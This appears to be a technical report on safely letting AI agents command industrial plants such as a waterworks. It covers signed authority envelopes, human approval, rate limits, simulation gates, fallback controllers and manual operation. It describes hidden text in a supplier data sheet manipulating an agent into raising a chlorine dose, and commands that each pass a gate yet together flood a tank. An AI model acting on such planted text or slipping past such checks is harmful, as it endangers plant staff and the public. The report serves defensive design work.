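*Prezta* (2026), a paper on proving that a gateway applied its policy, notes that the gateway becomes a critical component of the plant because all communication with the devices goes through it. A flaw in the gateway can give an attacker unrestricted access to everything behind it. The attacker wouldn't have to defeat the policy, because the gateway already has a connection to each device and often the passwords too. In the Booz Allen test, one SCADA gateway gave a model open connections to 14 devices.

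A second gateway helps if the first one breaks down, but not if both run the same faulty software. Shaw's system reduces this risk by checking each request with two separately written programs. If they disagree about which rules the request breaks, the system makes no decision. Shaw deliberately added hundreds of small errors to the programs' code, one at a time, and 343 of the altered versions could run. In 228 of these, the two programs disagreed on at least one test. The tests missed 86 of the changes, although some of those probably did not affect how the programs behaved.

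Five errors were in code that both programs shared, so both gave the same wrong answer. Shaw found these only by comparing the result with an answer that a person had written beforehand. The double check also means that a fault in either program can now stop legitimate requests.

A plant can limit the damage from a flaw in a gateway by giving each one less to control. The waterworks could use one gateway for chlorine dosing and another for the pumps, each with its own passwords. A third, for reading data, would not need write access. CISA advises plants to patch remote access systems and devices at the edge of the network more often than other OT equipment, partly because they enforce the boundaries between zones. If Ruth has her own route to the controllers, staff can take the agent's gateway offline for an update while the pumps keep running.

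## Who may command a plant: authority, human approval and official guidance

A gateway can refuse a chlorine dose of 8 milligrams per litre because it is out of range. If an agent asks for an in-range dose of 2.0, the gateway may have no evidence that anyone responsible for the plant agreed to the change. *Consented and Attributable Agent Authority for Operational-Technology Control Actions* (Morrison, 2026) proposes that every control action from an agent carry evidence of that agreement. The proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working document of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. Morrison posted it in July 2026, and Morrison and Whiteside (2026) revised it on 31 August.

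### The envelope for one command

Suppose a technician is about to clean the chlorine sensor at the utility that doses 1.8 milligrams per litre. The sensor will read close to zero when it is out of the water, and in automatic mode the pump would then add as much chlorine as it can. The utility's agent therefore asks to switch dosing pump P-101 to manual. Under the proposal, the request needs a Command Authority Envelope, a signed set of data with five parts.

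| Part | What it could contain here | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identity | The dosing agent's identifier and a signature made with its own key | Which software sent the request |
| Principal | A reference to the operations manager | Whose authority the agent is using |
| Authorisation grant | The manager's signed permission for this agent to change the mode of P-101, valid until Friday evening | That the manager allowed this type of action on this pump |
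| Binding moment | The duty operator's signature on this one switch to manual, valid for five minutes | That a person decided on this action now |
| Audit record | A signed entry in a log that accepts additions but no changes, linking the other parts to the pump and the time | Who was responsible, if anyone investigates later |

The grant is a standing permission, so by itself it would let the agent switch the pump to manual at three in the morning with nobody watching. The operator's approval covers a single switch, at a time when the operator can make sure somebody is watching. The July version called the grant "consent" and required it to name the equipment, the type of action and an expiry date. Morrison and Whiteside added that it must name the agent and carry the manager's signature.

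A gateway between the office and plant networks checks the envelope. It confirms that the agent's signature is genuine, that the grant covers this agent, pump and action, and that the manager hasn't withdrawn it. It then checks that the operator's approval is for the same pump and action, hasn't expired, and carries a signature the plant already trusts. If all the checks pass, the gateway can send the PLC an ordinary command.

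Each approval works only once, so the gateway must keep a list of used approvals that survives a restart. A backup gateway complicates this, because an approval used on one gateway might work again on the other. Morrison and Whiteside therefore require a plant to assign each piece of equipment to a single gateway, or else refuse the command.

If the gateway sends the command and can't find out whether the pump switched, it must record the outcome as unresolved and must not rely on the agent's account of what happened. A retry needs a new envelope and a new decision by the operator. The operator can then check the equipment before deciding, which matters most for commands that do harm if repeated, such as adding five litres of chemical.

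The audit record has to be in the envelope before the gateway sends the command, but it must also include whether the outcome is unresolved, which nobody can know until afterwards. An implementation would presumably fill this gap with a second log entry.

### Which commands need a person

The proposal has three classes of action, each with its own requirements.

| Class | Example at the utility | Agent identity and audit record | Principal and grant | Human decision |
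|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observe | Read the chlorine level | Required if the plant applies the scheme to readings | Optional | Optional |
| Adjust | Move the dose from 1.8 to 2.0 | Required | Required | Recommended |
| State-change | Switch P-101 to manual | Required | Required | Required |

An adjustment is a change within limits that the plant has already approved as safe. A state-change affects safety or reliability, or goes outside those limits. A change to the same setpoint can therefore be either, depending on the value requested. If the approved range is 1.5 to 2.5, a request for 2.0 is an adjustment and a request for 8 is a state-change, so a request with a misplaced decimal point would go to the operator for a signature. The utility could instead refuse 8 outright, which is safer if there is never a good reason to use it.

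The grant must name the setpoint and the type of action, but a range is optional. The plant needs a separate check on the value, such as the dose rule in Cedar, for the gateway to determine which class applies.

Each plant assigns its own commands to the classes, based on its engineers' study of the hazards. Morrison and Whiteside forbid moving an action to a lower class to avoid the approval step. But a busy plant could classify pump modes as adjustments from the start, and nothing in the envelope would reveal the mistake.

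### Safety systems stay outside the check

The gateway must refuse a command if any required part of the envelope is missing, expired, withdrawn or impossible to verify, including when the gateway can't reach the information it needs. However, no safety system may depend on this check. An emergency shutdown or a protective relay must work even when every network and identity service is down.

*ATTP for Industrial Control Systems* (Sharif, 2026), a rival Internet-Draft, gives each agent a trust level from L0 (unverified) to L4 (identified by a key held in hardware), and a gateway rejects commands from agents whose level is too low. The draft also applies this requirement to the inputs of safety functions. Morrison and Whiteside object that a safety function would then become unavailable when the identity system had problems.

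Their objection is sound. Sharif requires a backup gateway that takes over within 100 milliseconds and a hardware bypass that someone turns on with a physical key, but an automatic shutdown shouldn't have to wait for that person. Sharif is right to worry about safety equipment, though, and cites a 2017 attack in which intruders sent unsigned commands to a safety controller. A plant can address both problems by checking who may change a safety system's settings while letting the system act on its own readings.

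### An individual draft that plants cannot yet install

Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft, and the IETF has not endorsed this one. The August revision expires on 4 March 2027 unless a newer one replaces it. The draft relies on several other individual drafts, many of them also by Morrison, which could change too.

Morrison and Whiteside report that no interoperable implementation of the envelope exists. Some of its five parts have working software. For example, one team has written three versions of the grant and approval software, and an outside developer's version passes some of the same tests. But the draft doesn't define how to combine the parts into one message, or how to attach that message to a Modbus command.

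Sharif's draft defines message formats for Modbus, OPC UA, MQTT and another protocol for small devices. Morrison and Whiteside say a plant could carry their envelope inside these formats for ordinary commands. Sharif's trust levels still need work. Writing one register over Modbus requires level L2, but publishing a setpoint change over MQTT requires L3, so an agent might be allowed to change the chlorine dose through one protocol but not the other.

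An old PLC would still receive a plain Modbus command, whatever format a plant chose for the envelope. The envelope would therefore not cover routes that bypass the gateway, and neither would any other check in the gateway.

### Withdrawn grants, forced refusals and manipulated agents

Morrison and Whiteside discuss three problems that their design does not fully solve.

Many plants are disconnected from outside networks for long periods, which makes it difficult to withdraw a grant. During that time the gateway has to use a stored list of withdrawn grants, and the plant must set a maximum age for the list. If the limit is 24 hours and the operations manager withdraws the agent's grant just after the plant loses its connection, the agent could continue to use the grant for almost a day. With a limit of one hour, the agent would lose access sooner, but any outage of more than an hour would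 also block all its legitimate commands. Morrison and Whiteside require plants to declare these limits but don't recommend values. Sharif wants a withdrawal to reach every gateway within one second, which is possible only while the gateways are connected. In either design, withdrawing a grant can't undo a command that has already reached the equipment.

An attacker can also use the refusal rule to stop legitimate commands. If the attacker damages the gateway's stored keys or sets its clock forward so that every approval looks expired, the gateway will refuse everything the agent sends. Zhan and colleagues saw a similar effect in their household test, where forged messages led an agent to reject its real operator. Storing the necessary data locally prevents some of these attacks. The best protection is again a separate route for the operators, so that they can still control the plant when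 the agent is blocked.

Manipulated agents are a harder problem, because a valid envelope "proves authority, not intent". Suppose hidden text in a supplier's data sheet leads the agent to raise the chlorine dose to 2.5 and keep it there. The dose is in the approved range, so the change counts as an adjustment, and the agent already has a valid grant. The gateway would therefore accept the command without requiring human approval. The audit record would identify the agent and the manager but might not mention the data sheet.

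For a state-change, the agent can't forge the operator's signature, so an attacker has to deceive the operator as well.

### What governments advise

In the December 2025 principles, CISA and its partners warn that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical industrial decisions independently, and that it can invent plausible but false information. They say language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. They also advise plants to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, both for safety and because AI may respond too slowly for some processes. They add that when AI directly influences equipment, a problem can escalate before operators know about it.

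Safety decisions are only a small part of running a plant. Whether a boiler may exceed its pressure limit is a safety decision, and under this advice a language model should play no part in it. Raising a chlorine dose from 1.8 to 2.0, within a range that engineers have approved, is closer to ordinary control, where the agencies want plants to limit the use of language models but don't rule it out.

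The May 2026 guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners is stricter. It confines agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and recommends human approval before any high-impact action. The system's designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions need approval. The guidance also warns that agents can work faster than people can monitor them. It is mainly about office computing and refers readers to the December principles for managing AI in OT.

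The proposed adjust class fits the December principles better than the May guidance. A small change of dose may be low-risk if the plant has good independent protection, but a town's drinking water is hard to describe as non-sensitive. A utility that followed the May guidance closely would probably use its agent for reports and maintenance schedules and leave the dose to its operators. The same guidance recommends giving agents more access in stages, as evidence of their reliability grows, and removing it after failures.

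The December principles are voluntary and create no legal obligations. *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) reports that NIST, CISA and the US National Security Agency added ten voluntary practices in October. These cover how to prepare for, detect, respond to, recover from and report incidents in which an agent goes rogue.

### Why some companies want agents to do more

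Supporters of giving agents more authority usually argue from the size of modern infrastructure. *Agentic Operations for Electric Utilities in Deterministic Infrastructure Control*, a trade article from Electricity Forum, says a large electric utility may have more than 100,000 pieces of equipment, too many for conventional automation alone. It proposes letting agents start repairs through fixed workflows with permission checks and audit, but calls unlimited autonomy an unacceptable risk.

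Kolhe (2026), in *AI Security*, argues that people can't review every decision in a system that makes thousands a minute, and that software should therefore enforce the limits and refer only exceptional cases to a person. For example, a water plant's agent might have to keep a reservoir between two levels, stay below a maximum pressure, and call an operator about anything else. Kolhe works for Okta, which sells identity and access software and would benefit if plants adopted this approach.

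Kolhe's sample credential would not enforce those limits by itself. It specifies a user, an agent, a manufacturing API and an expiry time, and it gives permission to write to actuators. It doesn't specify a particular valve or pump, or a maximum pressure, so another component would have to check the device and the pressure.

Speed is also an argument for letting AI act in OT, especially in defence. *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, a November 2026 report by the industry group OT Cyber Coalition, warns that attackers are using AI to target industrial controllers faster than traditional defences can keep up. Its recommendations to the US government include enabling AI-based defences in OT. These defences would need limits, as would any agent that can isolate a controller.

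Several vendors already sell or distribute connectors that can write to live controllers, and CISA expects more devices with built-in AI for engineering and for modifying control. There is much less public evidence that operators use such features without supervision. In Microsoft's network, the best-documented large deployment so far, agents must leave changes to core systems to playbooks.

Neither Electricity Forum nor Kolhe proposes giving agents unlimited control, so in practice they disagree mostly about routine changes within approved limits. A PLC already makes such changes many times a second without approval, but engineers can test its program beforehand.

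CISA advises companies to consider first whether an established technology would do the job. At the water utility, the existing controller keeps the chlorine near its setpoint. An agent that adjusts the setpoint a few times a day might save an operator ten minutes, which is a weak reason to accept any extra risk to drinking water. A grid operator with thousands of minor faults a day has a stronger case for using an agent, provided it can show that no command within the agent's limits is dangerous.

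### When human approval works

A person can approve a command only if the process can wait. The technician can wait three minutes to clean the sensor, but no person can approve a protection message that must arrive within 3 milliseconds. Conditions can change during even a short wait. IETF's *AgentEnvelope Authority and Legitimacy* (2026), another Internet-Draft, notes that a command can remain properly signed after new facts have made it illegitimate. If the technician postpones the cleaning two minutes after the operator signs, the approval remains valid for another three minutes.

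The number of requests matters even more. If an agent at a utility with 100,000 pieces of equipment proposes one change to each of them every 30 days, it makes about 3,300 requests a day. At one minute each, reviewing them takes 55 hours a day, or seven people working eight-hour shifts with no breaks. An agent that proposes ten changes a night would take up ten minutes of one operator's time.

The approver's screen must also show the action being signed. *EP Authorization Receipts* (2026), an individual IETF draft that the envelope's approval step relies on, describes the risk that the screen shows a different action. For example, the operator might read "Switch P-101 to manual" while the signed data names P-102. The draft requires the description on screen to come from the exact data that the signature covers. For the most important actions, a second device must also show the main values,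 using software that doesn't come from the company running the approval system.

The agent may add a reason for its request, but a manipulated agent could write a persuasive lie. The draft therefore limits the reason to 280 characters of plain text and requires the screen to label it as unverified. If an action needs two approvers, an attacker could give each a different reason, so the software has to check that the reasons match.

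A signature proves that the operator approved a request, but not that they understood it. Even an accurate description may be inadequate. For example, "Switch P-101 to manual" omits that the chlorine dose will double if the water flow halves. A useful screen would also show the current flow, the last chlorine reading and whether the technician has arrived.

People may also stop reading requests after they have approved hundreds of harmless ones. *EP Authorization Receipts* describes this as the usual way human approval fails when there are many requests, but it cites no measurements. Parkinson and colleagues cite a 93% approval rate for one company's coding agent. This may be a sign of such fatigue, but careful reviewers would have approved about the same proportion if 93% of the requests were sensible. To measure fatigue, researchers would need to know what share of bad requests people approved,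 and whether that share grew with the number of requests they had to review.

The same draft recommends monitoring how quickly people sign and how often they refuse. If the median approval takes two seconds and the request takes fifteen to read, most approvers probably aren't reading it. The draft also recommends drills, agreed in advance, in which the screen shows a different action from the one being signed. A plant could extend these drills to requests that are simply bad ideas, as long as the gateway blocks them even when someone approves.

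For example, if operators reject 15 of 20 planted requests in a year, they catch about 75%. Four or five of the roughly 18 wrong changes a year estimated earlier for a current model would then get through. The true number could be higher, because real mistakes may be harder to spot than planted ones. This is much better than no review, but the plant still needs protection against commands that a person has approved by mistake.

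The volume of requests and reviewer fatigue are good reasons to reserve human approval for rare, dangerous actions. All other commands then need firm limits, because nobody will review them.

Approvers also need to know the process well enough to disagree with the agent. CISA warns that operators who rely on AI may lose the skills to run equipment by hand. The IT Nerd (2026), in *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*, cites a SANS Institute survey in which only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operation for more than 48 hours. The survey doesn't show that AI caused the problem, but it suggests that many plants already have little capacity for manual operation.

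### Standards and law

IEC 62443 is an international series of security standards for industrial control systems, and NERC CIP is the set of cyber security rules for the North American power grid. According to Morrison and Whiteside, both require companies to identify who acts on a system, control what they may do, and make important actions auditable. Neither defines how an agent's command should carry proof of this. Morrison and Whiteside hope companies will adopt the envelope because it produces evidence they already need for compliance.

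IEC 62443 binds a company only if a law, a regulator or a contract requires it, so it has no single start date. IEC's *Security for industrial automation and control systems* (2025) adds guidance on applying IEC 62443 to internet-connected industrial devices. NERC CIP is mandatory for the parts of the grid it covers but does not apply to waterworks. Each NERC CIP standard has its own effective date.

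The EU AI Act classifies AI as high-risk when it is a safety component in critical infrastructure such as water, gas and electricity. Kolhe notes that Article 14 then requires human oversight, and Sharif also cites Article 12, on record-keeping. An agent that writes maintenance reports would probably not count as a safety component, but one that could override a pressure limit might. These requirements were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest, so companies need to check which date is in force.

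Greig (2026), in *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules*, reports that the OT Cyber Coalition asked CISA in October for a directive that would make some security rules mandatory for OT owned by US federal agencies. These agencies use more than 8,000 buildings, with their own heating, power, water and door-access systems. The directive would not cover OT that federal agencies don't own, such as a town's waterworks.

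## Protecting the process when a permitted command is wrong

An agent can have a valid grant, keep every setting within its approved range and still cause a flood. Suppose the storage tank at Ruth's waterworks has room for another 40 cubic metres, and water flows in and out at 100 cubic metres an hour. The policy lets the agent raise the inflow to as much as 110 and cut the outflow to as little as 90. If the agent sets both to those limits, the tank gains 20 cubic metres an hour and will be full in two hours.

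The danger depends on the difference between the two flows and on the space left in the tank, so a separate range for each flow can't capture it. A better rule predicts the state of the tank and limits how quickly the space can shrink:

headroom after the next hour ≥ (1 − γ) × headroom now

Headroom is the free space, and γ (gamma) is the largest share of it that the tank may lose in an hour. With γ = 0.25, the check gives these results:

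| Flows | Headroom now | Headroom in an hour | Minimum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 in, 100 out | 40 | 30 | 30 | Pass |
| 110 in, 90 out | 40 | 20 | 30 | Fail |
| 110 in, 100 out, one hour later | 30 | 20 | 22.5 | Fail |

Even the higher inflow alone passes the check for only an hour. The tank may then lose only 7.5 cubic metres of headroom in the next hour, so the inflow has to drop to 107.5 cubic metres an hour. If the tank passes the check every hour, its headroom after *n* hours is at least 40 × 0.75ⁿ cubic metres, which is about 9.5 after five hours and never reaches zero. But the check has to run every hour, even when the agent sends nothing, and some component has to lower the inflow when the check fails. A check that ran only on new requests would approve the inflow of 110 once and let the tank fill in four hours.

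Control engineers call a safety margin used in this way a control barrier function. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a version for systems that act at intervals, which limits how much the margin can shrink at each step. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), a survey of language models in control systems, describes filters that change an unsafe command just enough to make it safe instead of refusing it. At the waterworks, such a filter could accept the outflow of 90 and lower the inflow to 100. The agent would need to know about the change, or it might base its next decision on the wrong inflow.

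### A process model and trustworthy sensors

The prediction is only as accurate as the model that produces it. Suppose a pipe missing from the model adds another 15 cubic metres an hour. The check approves an inflow of 110 cubic metres an hour because it predicts 30 cubic metres of headroom after an hour, but the real headroom is then 15. The check next limits the predicted gain to 3.75 cubic metres an hour, while the real gain is 18.75. The tank overflows 48 minutes later, even though the level sensor has been correct throughout.

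Even with a perfect model, the check can fail if a sensor is faulty. If the inflow is 110 cubic metres an hour, the tank gains 10 an hour. If the level sensor sticks when 40 cubic metres of headroom remain, the check predicts 30 every hour and passes because the minimum is 30. After four hours, the tank overflows. Software could catch the fault by comparing the level reading with the flows, since the reading should change as the tank fills. A second sensor of a different type would also help.

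*Agreement Is Not Assurance* (2026), a paper on safety gates for electricity grids, points out that earlier work did not test such gates with corruption in the evidence that both the agent and the gate rely on. If both read the same stuck sensor, the gate will agree with the agent and add no protection.

### Range and rate limits in the controller

The simplest protection is a limit in the PLC's own program, which needs no prediction and also applies to commands that bypass the agent's gateway. As well as limiting a value's range, the program can apply a rate limit to how fast it changes. Suppose each flow can change only at the start of each hour, and by at most 5 cubic metres an hour. The agent would need two steps to reach 110 in and 90 out. The tank would gain 10 cubic metres in the first hour and 20 an hour after that, so it would fill in two and a half hours instead of two. The rate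 limit gives Ruth another half hour to notice, but doesn't prevent the flood.

*Narrow and Deep* (2026) describes more thorough limits for a language-model agent on commercial air-handling equipment that dries the air in industrial rooms. Separate code checks that the agent may change the setting, that the value is in range and that no person has changed the plant recently. It then limits the size of each step, the change per hour and the total change, and enforces a waiting time between changes. The check for recent human changes prevents the agent from immediately undoing an operator's correction, and the limit on total change stops it from moving the setting a long way in small steps.

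### Trying a command in a simulation

A plant can test a proposed command on a digital twin, a simulation that starts from the plant's current state. The software applies the command to the simulation, runs it forward for perhaps half an hour, and looks for readings that pass a limit. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with checking a command against fixed rules. A rule can confirm that a requested temperature is within the permitted range, but only a simulation can predict that the plant won't reach it because the cooling valve is already fully open. Checking rules is much faster, so an agent has time for more attempts.

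In *From Detection to Action* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026), the same group tested how agents responded to faults such as leaks and failing pumps in two simulated plants. On a mixing unit with four tanks, GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in all 60 runs and GPT-4o-mini in 51. The results list five faults with ten runs each, so the other ten runs apparently had no fault. On a chemical reactor with three kinds of fault, GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in 28 of 30 runs and GPT-4o-mini in 23.

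Sending a rejected proposal back to the agent helped in the reactor tests, but it didn't always produce an acceptable one. When the cooling valve stuck nearly closed, GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in all ten runs, usually after about two corrections. GPT-4o-mini succeeded in only four, and most of its failures came from running out of attempts. A fixed backup policy then took over, and the run counted as a failure even if the plant kept running. Both GPT models are small and older, and current ones would probably propose better actions. But engineers would still have to model faults in advance, because a digital twin can test responses only to the faults it includes.

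### Comparing checks on the same faults

*OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) compares five ways of checking an agent's proposals. The tests used a simulated acetone plant with eight automatic control loops, 22 alarms and 11 independent safety functions. Each scenario had one to three faults, such as a failed pump or a false pressure reading. Without an agent, the plant stopped in 18 of the 20 scenarios. The agent could change setpoints, reduce production and start spare pumps.

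These are the results for GPT-5 nano when it could make a new decision every five minutes:

| Check before execution | Plant stops in 20 scenarios | Saving compared with no agent |
|---|---|---|
| Valid format and range only | 9 | $179,000 |
| Approval by a second call to the same model | 11 | $135,000 |
| Simulation | 5 | $260,000 |
| Fixed rules on evidence, authority and procedure | 5 | $259,000 |
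| The same rules and a simulation | 6 | $237,000 |

Six of the safety functions stop the plant on purpose, so a stop is not necessarily an accident. The savings depend on assumed costs, including $20,000 per stop.

Asking a second copy of the model for approval was worse than having no further check. The second copy approved some actions that led to stops and rejected others that might have helped. In a separate set of runs with the much smaller Llama 3.2 3B, the plant stopped 13 times with no further check, 15 times with the model as judge, and 7 times with fixed rules.

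Vyas and Mercangöz ran each combination only once, so the difference between five and six stops means little. They also paused the simulated plant while the agent was thinking and used an exact copy of the plant as the digital twin, whereas real checks would have to work with delays and an imperfect model. The fixed rules did as well as the simulation without predicting anything, which is encouraging for plants without a good model. However, the rule files included the 20 test cases, so the rules may suit these faults better than unexpected ones. In four scenarios with lost cooling, none of the single actions that Vyas and Mercangöz tried could have prevented a stop, so no check could have prevented one by choosing among them.

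*ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) is a framework for judging an agent's proposed action separately from its diagnosis. An agent may correctly identify a cooling failure but propose a fix that relies on a suspect sensor or exceeds its authority. Under the framework's rules, a good score elsewhere can't make up for such a proposal. Waiting, checking a reading and calling a person all count as valid actions.

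### A series of commands that each pass

When the OperAItor setup adds a simulation to the fixed rules, it rejects any command predicted to push the process past a safety limit within 30 minutes. It also rejects any command that would reduce the safety margin by more than 0.2 compared with taking no action, where the margin is 1 in normal operation and 0 at the limit.

On the tank, this test would block the two changes if made together but allow them one at a time. If 40 cubic metres is the normal headroom, making both changes at once cuts the margin after half an hour to 0.75, compared with 1 for no action, and the test blocks them because of that 0.25 difference. If the agent first raises only the inflow, the margin falls to 0.875, which is allowed. When it then asks to cut the outflow, "no action" already includes the higher inflow. The second change therefore makes the margin only 0.125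 worse and passes, and the tank fills in about two hours. The hourly check on headroom avoids this gap because it compares each prediction with the space available now.

Rosenthal (2026) observed a similar problem in *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*. Every five minutes, an agent proposed purity targets for a simulated distillation column, which separates a mixture into two products. A gate simulated the next 30 minutes under each proposal and checked the results against nine limits. If a proposal failed, the gate kept the last target it had accepted.

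After a disturbance, the agent sometimes adopted the column's current, impure output as its new target, and the purity then drifted further. The gate accepted each early step because the column would stay within its limits for the next half hour. By the time the gate blocked a proposal, the last accepted target had already drifted. In one case, the gate rejected the agent's attempt to return to the original target because the sudden change would have required an impossible flow. The gate still greatly reduced the damage, cutting the 95th percentile of the control error from 11.46 to 0.77 in one operating condition, but it held the column near the limit instead of restoring normal operation. Changing one line of the agent's instructions reduced the share of runs that drifted from six in ten to none.

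The gate also blocked many sensible proposals. Across 200 runs, it blocked 590 of 1,839 proposals, 534 of them because the target purity was exactly at a safety limit, so even a tiny overshoot counted as a violation. In one operating condition, all 50 runs ended at the first step. The waterworks would have the same problem if it set the tank's normal level at the level that triggers a refusal, so engineers need to leave a margin between the two.

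Rosenthal also compared the agent without the gate to a conventional predictive controller. The agent's error was about a third of the controller's when the column had to reach its target from an unusual starting point, but about ten times the controller's when holding the column steady against disturbances. A plant could reasonably leave steady regulation to its existing controller and use an agent only when conditions call for a new plan.

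*Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management* (2026) reports a better result with a stronger model. Anthropic's Sonnet 5 kept a simulated chemical plant within its hard limits in all 39 episodes, while a reduced version of the ordinary control system did so in 24. In one episode, the agent switched on automatic corrections to the mixture and lowered production. In the 15 episodes where reduced control failed, the agent kept average peak pressure about the same as full conventional control did, with roughly 19% less raw material going in. The agent therefore made up for missing automation, but the comparison is not evidence that it would improve a plant with complete automation.

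### A trusted controller that takes over

Rejecting a command leaves the plant as it is, which doesn't help if a tank is already filling. The Simplex design adds a controller that can take over. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts: a capable controller that nobody can fully trust, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that selects which one is in charge. Engineers first proposed the design for testing new controllers on equipment where a mistake could be dangerous.

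At the waterworks, the agent could adjust both flows while the monitor tracks the level. If the level rises too far, the monitor blocks the agent and hands control to a short PLC program that closes the inlet valve. According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), the purpose is to limit the capable controller's authority without having to prove the controller safe. This approach suits a language model, since nobody can test everything it might do.

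The hard part is choosing when to switch to the backup controller. Suppose the inlet valve takes half an hour to close while the tank gains up to 20 cubic metres an hour, so up to 10 cubic metres could enter before the valve is shut. A monitor that switches with 15 cubic metres of headroom prevents the overflow, but one that waits until 5 may be too late. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (2026) concludes that a safe switching rule depends on how well engineers know the region from which the backup controller can still recover. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) stresses that an alarm isn't enough, and that designers should report the backup's maximum delay and the sensors it depends on.

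The monitor should measure the tank's level as well as read back the setpoints, because PLCBench found that a controller can accept a value that has no effect on the process.

### Independent safety systems

The last automatic layer should work even if the agent, the gateway and the PLC are all wrong. For the tank, it could be a float switch near the top, wired directly to a separate valve on the inlet pipe. The switch needs no network connection or login, and no message can change the height at which it closes the valve.

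In OperAItor, the safety functions use the true state of the simulated plant instead of the readings the ordinary controllers receive. In one scenario, the reactor's pressure sensor reads 1.2 bar too low, so the ordinary controller acts on a false reading, but the safety functions still respond to the real pressure. A real plant needs separate sensors to get this benefit. The agents can't change the safety limits or override a safety command.

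A correct safety command can still fail if the equipment is broken. The OperAItor safety logic may command a vent to open fully, but if the vent is damaged, too little gas escapes. Plants therefore need to test the equipment as well as the software. An agent can also safely do less when protection is weaker. While the float switch is out of service for repairs, the waterworks should stop the agent from changing the flows.

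### Stopping an agent without stopping the plant

If the waterworks switches off its agent after the agent has set the flows to 110 and 90, the PLC keeps those values and the tank keeps filling, so the waterworks also has to correct the flows.

The fastest way to withdraw access is usually to have the gateway stop forwarding the agent's commands and discard any that are waiting. Staff should then revoke the agent's credentials, which takes many companies more than a day. They also need to stop any scheduled jobs or other agents still acting on the first agent's instructions. Ruth's own route to the controllers should stay open throughout.

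Next, the plant has to return to ordinary automation with suitable settings. Software could restore the last values an operator approved, but those may be wrong if a pump has failed since then. It would be safer to show Ruth the agent's recent changes next to the current readings and let her choose the settings. If the tank could fill before she responds, the trusted controller should act first.

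SecurityBuzz's *AI Is Moving Into Operational Technology*, which summarises official guidance, lists manual control, a frozen setting and an isolated observation mode as possible safe states when a model fails. Freezing the tank's settings at 110 and 90 would cause the flood. A frozen setting is safe only where the process stays within its limits without further adjustment. Engineers have to choose the fallback for each piece of equipment, and should test it before connecting an agent. CISA and its partners advise including AI in a plant's incident response plans, and those plans would be a sensible place to record the fallbacks.

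### How long people can run a plant by hand

If the ordinary automation is also unusable, for example because an attacker has changed the PLC's program, people have to run the plant themselves, which may mean reading gauges on site, turning valves and phoning one another. Resilience in such disruptions is one of the three areas covered in the OT Cyber Coalition's November report, which drew on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants. Its evidence includes the SANS figure of 15% for full manual operation beyond 48 hours.

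SANS Institute (2025) surveyed more than 330 industrial security professionals and found that almost one in five incidents took over a month to remediate fully. The full report, *2025 State of ICS/OT Security Survey* (2025), adds that organisations contained 60% of incidents within 48 hours and that 40% of incidents disrupted operations. A plant may not need to run by hand for the whole month of remediation, since it may restart its automation while staff are still repairing other systems. But a plant that can manage only two days by hand has little time to spare if the repair goes badly.

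A plant can have a written plan without having this ability. In SANS Institute's 2023 survey, 56% of organisations had a documented and exercised plan for running their engineering systems in a reduced or manual way during an attack. That figure can't be compared directly with the 15%, because a plan may cover only a few hours or part of the plant. In a useful exercise, staff would disconnect the agent for a whole shift, then run some equipment without its usual automation, and record how many people the plant needed and what went wrong.

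Some plants may be unable to follow good advice quickly. John Strand, owner of Black Hills Information Security, told The IT Nerd that the Coalition's recommendations are sound but that companies needed them 15 or 20 years ago. He said operators can't isolate some old systems without serious operational problems. A plant with such systems has a strong reason to keep an agent away from control, since it may have no good fallback if the agent causes trouble.

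### A defence that restarts the process

Automatic defences also need these protections. In *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems*, Le and Stadler (2026) trained a defensive agent to decide whether to reboot a live process. The agent learns by trial and error to keep a numerical penalty low (reinforcement learning) and contains no language model. The test network had three supervisory computers and two water tanks, each tank with its own PLC. Every 30 seconds, the agent could do nothing, reset one computer, reset one tank's process, or reset everything. A reset reboots the target and changes its login details and network address, which can interrupt operation.

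The agent uses its packet counts to estimate how far the attack has progressed. In tests against three kinds of attacker, the best version performed nearly as well as an idealised agent that could see everything. Pogorelec points out that the estimates depend on a model of how the attacker behaves, which a real plant wouldn't have. Le and Stadler did not study whether their model carries over to other networks or attacks.

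The penalties largely determine how readily the agent interrupts the plant. Each 30-second period with a corrupted tank process carries a penalty of 10 points, and resetting that process carries a penalty of 3. Le and Stadler also tested a simpler rule that resets a process when the expected penalty for corruption exceeds the penalty for a reset. With these numbers, the rule triggers a reset once the estimated probability of corruption passes 30%, since 0.3 × 10 = 3. If the estimates are accurate, about seven in ten resets made just above that threshold would interrupt a healthy process.

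A reset carries a penalty of 3 points whether the tank is half empty or about to overflow. Le and Stadler acknowledge that they did not consider operational safety and plan to add safety constraints. If the penalty for a reset at a dangerous moment were 12 points, the simple rule would never trigger one then, because even certain corruption carries a penalty of only 10 points per period. A strict ban on resets in certain states would be clearer, provided operators had another way to remove the attacker.

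*Self-Adaptive Multi-Agent LLM-Based Security Pattern Selection for IoT Systems* (Jamshidi, Khomh and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter check on a defensive agent. Language models propose combinations of ten known defences, such as blocking a device or dividing the network, and fixed code rejects any that conflict or exceed the gateway's computing and energy budgets. In workloads of 500 and 1,000 decisions, the system never activated conflicting defences. But the budgets cover only the gateway and not a physical process, so at the waterworks the same check could approve blocking the pump controller's connection while the tank had only ten minutes of headroom left. To prevent that, the code would also need the tank's level and flows, and a rule that keeps the connection open until someone has made the tank safe.
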